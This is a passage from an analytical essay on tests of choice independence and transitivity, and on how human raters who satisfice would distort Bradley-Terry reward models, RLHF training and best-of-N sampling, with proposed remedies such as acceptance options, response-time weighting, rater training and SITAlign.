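| Cyclic | Chooses in a cycle for four blocks, uses X, Y, Z for two, then reverses the cycle for four | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 1.53 |

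The triangle inequality gives the same result for all three raters, because each rater's probabilities around the cycle sum to 1.6. As in the earlier true-and-error example, it doesn't detect the cycles, which occur in eight of the cyclic rater's ten blocks.

The difference appears in how many of the three choices a rater reverses between each pair of blocks. The average is 1.6 for every rater in the table, but the switching rater reverses either all three choices or none, so the variance is much larger. Birnbaum's test compares this variance with its value after shuffling each question's answers between blocks. If choices are independent and identically distributed, shuffling shouldn't matter. For the switching rater, only one shuffle in 44,100 would give a variance as large as the real one. Birnbaum also tests whether people reverse more choices between blocks that are further apart, as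 they would if their preferences drifted.

Showing each pair twice within a block would give even clearer evidence, because the switching rater would answer the same way both times in every block, while the random rater would do so only 52% of the time.

Birnbaum applied both tests to one of the experiment's three sets of gambles. The variance test was significant for 4 of the 18 people, the drift test for 6, and at least one of the two for 8. Chance alone would produce about one significant result per test.

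Cha and colleagues replied that the error rates of these tests were unknown. They simulated independent choices with several sets of probabilities and found that tests with a nominal 5% error rate wrongly rejected independence 4.2% to 6.4% of the time. But even at a 6.4% error rate, six or more rejections among 18 people would occur less than once in a thousand experiments.

They also argued that the error rates depend on which option the analyst codes as 1 and which as 0. This can't be right, because Birnbaum's tests only count whether two answers differ, and swapping the codes leaves those counts unchanged. The gap between the simulated rates must therefore be due to chance or to some detail of the simulation.

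They also argued that the results don't replicate, because nobody failed consistently across all three sets of gambles. But two of the sets contained cash gambles so similar that participants couldn't have told them apart, and three of the four people who failed the variance test on one also failed it on the other. Across all three sets, the variance test was significant in 14 of 54 cases and the drift test in 15, whereas chance would produce about three of each.

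Cha and colleagues' best evidence for independence comes from an older test by Smith and Batchelder, which counts how often a person switches between successive showings of the same pair. The test rejected independence in only about 3% of 540 cases. But Cha and colleagues' version has little power when choices are lopsided. If someone chooses one gamble 18 times out of 20, they can switch between one and four times, and the test accepts any number of switches from about 0.1 to 6.8, so it can't reject independence whatever order the answers came in. It also examines each pair separately, so it can miss links between a person's answers to different pairs.

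The data therefore probably violate independence, but this doesn't show that Regenwetter and colleagues were wrong about transitivity, because people who switch between rankings would violate independence too. Cha and colleagues also dropped the first four showings of every pair, in case people were still settling in, and the random utility model fitted about as well as before.

One would need repeats within blocks to find out whether the frequencies hide cycles, and this experiment had none. Cha and colleagues object that true-and-error models, which use such repeats, let the analyst decide when preferences may change, although participants don't know where one block ends and the next begins. Birnbaum answers in his rejoinder that data can still contradict the model, for example if reversals within a block are more common in one direction than in the other.

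Chatbot comparisons are even more ambiguous, because they usually pool single votes from many people. If 60% of votes favour X over Y, Y over Z, and X over Z, the pool could consist of two groups with opposite rankings, of people who vary from one choice to the next, or partly of people who choose in cycles. Having each rater judge all three pairs in one sitting would help distinguish these cases. Raters with a stable ranking would produce cycles only by mistake. Satisficers who find all three responses acceptable, and read each pair in a new random order, would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. Maximisers who value the three responses equally, and whose random errors are independent across choices, would produce cycles at the same rate. Frequent cycles would therefore be evidence against stable rankings, but they wouldn't show that raters satisfice.

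## What would a reward model learn from raters who satisfice?

Bradley-Terry scores fitted to satisficers' votes separate acceptable responses from unacceptable ones and rank the unacceptable ones, but they don't show which acceptable response is better. In the running example, suppose the satisficer has a threshold of 60, reads the responses in their on-screen order, which is random, and clicks the wrong one 5% of the time. A then beats B in 50% of votes, and the better response wins 95% of votes in each of the other five pairs.

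If every pair gets the same number of votes, the best-fitting scores are those that predict each response's total wins. With one vote per pair, A and B each win 2.4 comparisons on average, C wins 1.05 and D 0.15. The table gives the resulting scores, with D set to 0 because only differences between scores matter.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to the rater | 80 | 70 | 40 | 30 |
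| Scores if raters follow Bradley-Terry | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Scores if raters satisfice, 5% errors | 4.31 | 4.31 | 1.96 | 0 |
| Scores if raters satisfice, 1% errors | 7.44 | 7.44 | 3.52 | 0 |

The reward model gives A and B the same score, although the rater values A more. The other gaps between scores depend on how often raters slip, not on how much better one response is. Cutting the error rate from 5% to 1% nearly doubles these gaps, even though the rater's utilities stay the same. If raters make no errors, A and B never lose to C, and C never loses to D, so widening those gaps always improves the fit. The gaps then grow without limit, and their size in practice would depend on when the developers stopped training.

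The scores also fit the votes badly. They predict that A beats C 91% of the time, A beats D 99% and C beats D 88%, when the true rate for each pair is 95%. About 50 independent votes on each pair would usually be enough to reject the single scale, but reward-model data seldom contain more than one vote per pair.

Ghafouri and colleagues list three assumptions behind RLHF: people have a preference between the responses, the task captures that preference, and combining many votes recovers the true signal. The first holds for a satisficer, who does prefer A to B, but the second fails because the vote records which response they read first. Collecting more votes only measures the 50% more precisely. In Xing's attention model, responses of different quality can also get similar scores, but there it happens because raters overlook the difference.

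### Optimising against these scores

The effect on a language model is an inference from the fitted scores, since no experiment has trained one on the votes of known satisficers. The standard training objective, with its penalty for drift, has a known solution, which *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) also uses:

share after training ∝ share before training × exp(score / λ),

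where a smaller λ means a weaker penalty. Suppose the starting model writes A, B, C and D equally often and λ is 1. Training on the satisficer's scores changes the shares to 47%, 47%, 5% and 1%. Training on the Bradley-Terry rater's scores gives A 72% and B 26%.

Because A and B have the same score, training doesn't change how often the language model writes one relative to the other, whatever λ is. A model that starts out writing B nine times as often as A will still do so afterwards. Once training has removed the bad responses, it can't raise the score any further.

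The votes also become less informative as the language model gets better. If 90% of its responses are acceptable, 81% of random pairs contain two acceptable responses, so only 190 of every 1,000 votes provide any information about quality. At 99%, only 20 do. Raters may raise their thresholds as they get used to better answers, which would make more votes informative again.

A bigger worry is that small biases could decide the ranking among acceptable responses, and training could then amplify them. Suppose B is shorter than A and raters read the shorter response first 60% of the time. With 5% errors, B beats A in 59% of their contests, so on those votes alone B's reward is 0.36 higher. If λ is 0.1, training multiplies the language model's odds of writing B instead of A by exp(3.6), or about 38.

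*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* works through a similar failure. A language model usually writes one of two responses, whose true acceptabilities are 0.9 and 0.6, but 2% of the time it writes a third, whose acceptability is 0.4. The reward puts 60% of its weight on acceptability and 40% on a spurious feature, and the third response has enough of that feature to score highest. Before training, the reward looks sound because it ranks the two common responses correctly. Training then makes the rare, bad response more likely. A reward model trained on satisficers' votes seems especially prone to this problem among good responses, because the votes give it no real difference in score that could outweigh a spurious one.

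Developers can also skip this training and use best-of-N sampling, in which the language model writes N responses and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every output correctly is always optimal for best-of-N, but can do worse than a less accurate one in RLHF. The tie between A and B therefore clearly hurts best-of-N. If the language model writes both equally often, the system returns A at most half the time, however many responses it samples. How well RLHF works depends on more than ranking errors.

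### When the scores recover the ranking

These results assume that every rater satisfices with the same threshold. If half the raters instead read both responses and choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, A wins 62% of votes against B. The reward model then ranks A above B correctly but learns a lead of 0.47 instead of the true 1. Trained raters with detailed guidelines may nearly all compare the responses in full, and the problem would then mostly disappear.

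Differences in thresholds also help the reward model learn the correct order. In the earlier example with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 100, the fitted scores for A, B, C and D are about 2.4, 2.0, 1.1 and 0. These scores compress the top of the scale, since A leads B by 0.4 and C leads D by 1.1 although both utility gaps are 10.

The order isn't guaranteed to be correct. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* points out that pooled Bradley-Terry scores rank responses by how often they win, as a Borda count does, not by average utility. The two rankings happen to agree in this example.

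A's lead over B comes entirely from the 30% of raters with thresholds above 70, who find B unacceptable. If everyone's threshold lay between 45 and 65, A and B would tie even though thresholds varied. Reading order also matters. In the earlier pool, where everyone read the shorter response first, B beat A even though thresholds varied widely.

A reward model may also rank A above B by extrapolating from other pairs. A and B tie when each response's score can vary independently, but a neural network scores responses by features they share. If the network uses a single feature that tracks utility perfectly and is fitted to the same votes with 5% errors, it scores A 0.77 above B, because the pairs with C and D show that more of the feature is better. The gap falls to 0.29 if 90% of the votes are on A and B, since those votes suggest that the feature doesn't matter.

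This works only if the quality that makes a response acceptable also makes one acceptable response better than another. If C and D are bad because they contain factual errors, and A is better than B because it is clearer, the network learns nothing about clarity from the votes on C and D.

### Asking what is acceptable

One remedy is to ask raters directly whether a response is good enough. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, let raters reject every response they are shown. They treat rejection as another option, with a utility that depends on the prompt, and assume that raters choose the option with the highest utility plus Gumbel noise. The score of a response is then its log-odds of being chosen over rejection. Unlike an ordinary Bradley-Terry score, this score has a meaningful zero, above which a response is acceptable.

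Rho and Lee tested this with a small language model writing positive film reviews. In ordinary best-of-N sampling on 1,000 prompts, the reward model accepted 104 unacceptable responses with one sample per prompt and 210 with 32. They then had the language model write up to two batches of 16 and stop after the first if its best response cleared a stricter threshold. This cut the number to 63, while average quality fell only slightly, from 0.486 to 0.466. The procedure is a form of satisficing by the system, not by raters. A sentiment classifier with added Gumbel noise supplied all the votes, so the experiment doesn't show how people would use the option.

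The option wouldn't help with A and B, because a satisficer would still take whichever they read first. Like Arena's button for two bad answers, it would also lose the ranking of C and D. Rho and Lee acknowledge that developers learn little from rejections when nearly every response is acceptable, and suggest that ordinary Bradley-Terry may be enough in that case. But if raters satisfice, Bradley-Terry fails there. They also note that HelpSteer2-Preference had a label for pairs with no valid response, but its compilers dropped those pairs before training.

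Showing each response on its own, as in the first stage of the experiment proposed earlier, removes the effect of reading order. If thresholds were spread evenly from 0 to 100, 80% of raters would accept A and 70% would accept B, so the acceptance rates would correctly rank A above B. If every rater had a threshold of 60, they would all accept both responses, and only a scale finer than accept or reject could separate A from B.

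### Timing the raters

Response times could add the missing information about strength of preference. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* uses a drift-diffusion model, in which the rater accumulates noisy evidence at an average rate v, the difference in utility between the two responses, and chooses when the evidence reaches b or −b. The probability of choosing the first response is σ(2bv), so the choices alone follow a Bradley-Terry model.

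The method counts each vote as +1 or −1 and multiplies it by a weight that depends on the time t the rater took to choose. For quick choices the weight is close to b/t − 1/b, where b is the decision boundary, so halving the time more than doubles the weight. The average of the weighted votes is an unbiased estimate of the average utility difference. In the earlier pool, where 70% of raters slightly prefer X and 30% strongly prefer Y, the second group would decide faster and their votes would get more weight, so the estimate would correctly favour Y. The boundary is unknown, but it can be inferred from the fastest responses if all raters have the same one.

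In simulations, the error of the Bradley-Terry estimate stopped falling as votes accumulated, while that of the response-time estimate kept falling. The paper's real data are 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one after a delay of up to a year. The target was the average of preferences fitted to each person separately. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the response-time estimate had a cosine similarity to the target of about 0.998 (an error of roughly 4 degrees), compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for Bradley-Terry (roughly 6 or 7 degrees). The improvement is small, and these choices took far less reading than chatbot responses do.

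For satisficers, the method doesn't recover the ranking of A and B. If the two are equally long, votes for each take equally long and the weighted votes cancel, so the estimate is zero. If B is a third shorter, raters who read B first and take it finish sooner, so the estimate favours B only because it is shorter. Reading time is a problem even with raters who compare in full, because they probably spend most of their time reading. The paper discusses how to adjust for time spent taking in the options, but standard preference datasets don't record times.

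### Changing how raters choose

Another approach is to leave the statistical model alone and change the raters' behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with a grid game in which a vehicle loses points for moving and gains them for collecting coins and reaching a goal. Participants learned the scoring, then compared pairs of short paths. The researchers tried to steer them towards one of two rules:

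- *Partial return*: prefer the path that earned more points.
- *Regret*: prefer the path that gave up fewer points compared with the best possible play.

The rules predict different choices when, for example, one path picks up a coin but leads away from the goal. The table shows how many choices each rule predicted correctly.

| Intervention | Rule | Control group | After intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
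| Show each path's value under the rule | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Train people to apply the rule | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Train them, then switch to a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Reword the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing raters the values had large effects, but doing so requires knowing the true reward, which is what RLHF is meant to learn. Training raters is more practical and worked for both rules in the original game. In the new game it worked only for partial return, which is easier to calculate. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved people towards partial return, while asking which reflected "better decision-making" had no clear effect. In a version of the game with random teleportation, neither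 of two reworded questions significantly moved people towards its intended rule.

The training and wording experiments had only nine or ten people per group, each making about 50 choices, and the tests treat those choices as independent. If the correlation between choices by the same person were just 0.05, the design effect would be about 3.5, and the wording result would no longer be significant. The training effects are more convincing because they are larger.

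After training on partial return in the original game, people's choices fitted the rule much better, but the rewards learned from those choices led to good play less often than the control group's did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of identifying rewards under partial return. Training can evidently also make people follow a rule they don't fully endorse. Asked how often they agreed with the rule, on a scale from 1 to 7, people trained on partial return averaged 4.2, compared with 6.3 for those trained on regret.

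These interventions suggest that instructions can change how raters choose, but none was aimed at early stopping, and raters can inspect a short path on a grid in seconds. To reduce satisficing, developers could require raters to open both responses or to name a strength of each before voting. Raters who have to open both can still skim the second, so developers would need to check that the position effect in good pairs shrinks.

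### Building thresholds into the language model

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (Chehade, Ghosal and colleagues, 2025) proposes SITAlign, a method that applies satisficing to text generation rather than to rating. As the language model writes each word or word fragment, SITAlign maximises one objective, such as helpfulness, while requiring others, such as harmlessness, to reach set thresholds in expectation. An objective that already meets its threshold gets no weight. This is closer to Simon's idea of separate thresholds for several goals than to satisficing with search, because the main objective has no "good enough" level.

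Chehade and colleagues adopt Simon's view that people satisfice, but they don't test it on raters. Their supporting evidence comes from GPT-4, which judged over 90% of responses harmless once their harmlessness score reached −12 on a scale from −36 to 0. This shows that one automated judge's verdicts level off, but not that human raters stop at a threshold.

In the main test, again judged by GPT-4, SITAlign's win-or-tie rate on helpfulness was 22.3% better than the rate for a method that maximises a weighted sum of objectives. The weighted-sum method scored higher on harmlessness, so part of SITAlign's gain in helpfulness came from accepting lower harmlessness.

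Thresholds suit the scores that satisficers would produce. In the running example, a cut-off of 3 on the scores with 5% errors separates A and B, which pass, from C and D, which fail. This is the only distinction the votes reliably support. Pushing the score above the cut-off would mainly reward reading habits and spurious features. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves open whether stopping at a threshold reduces this kind of over-optimisation.
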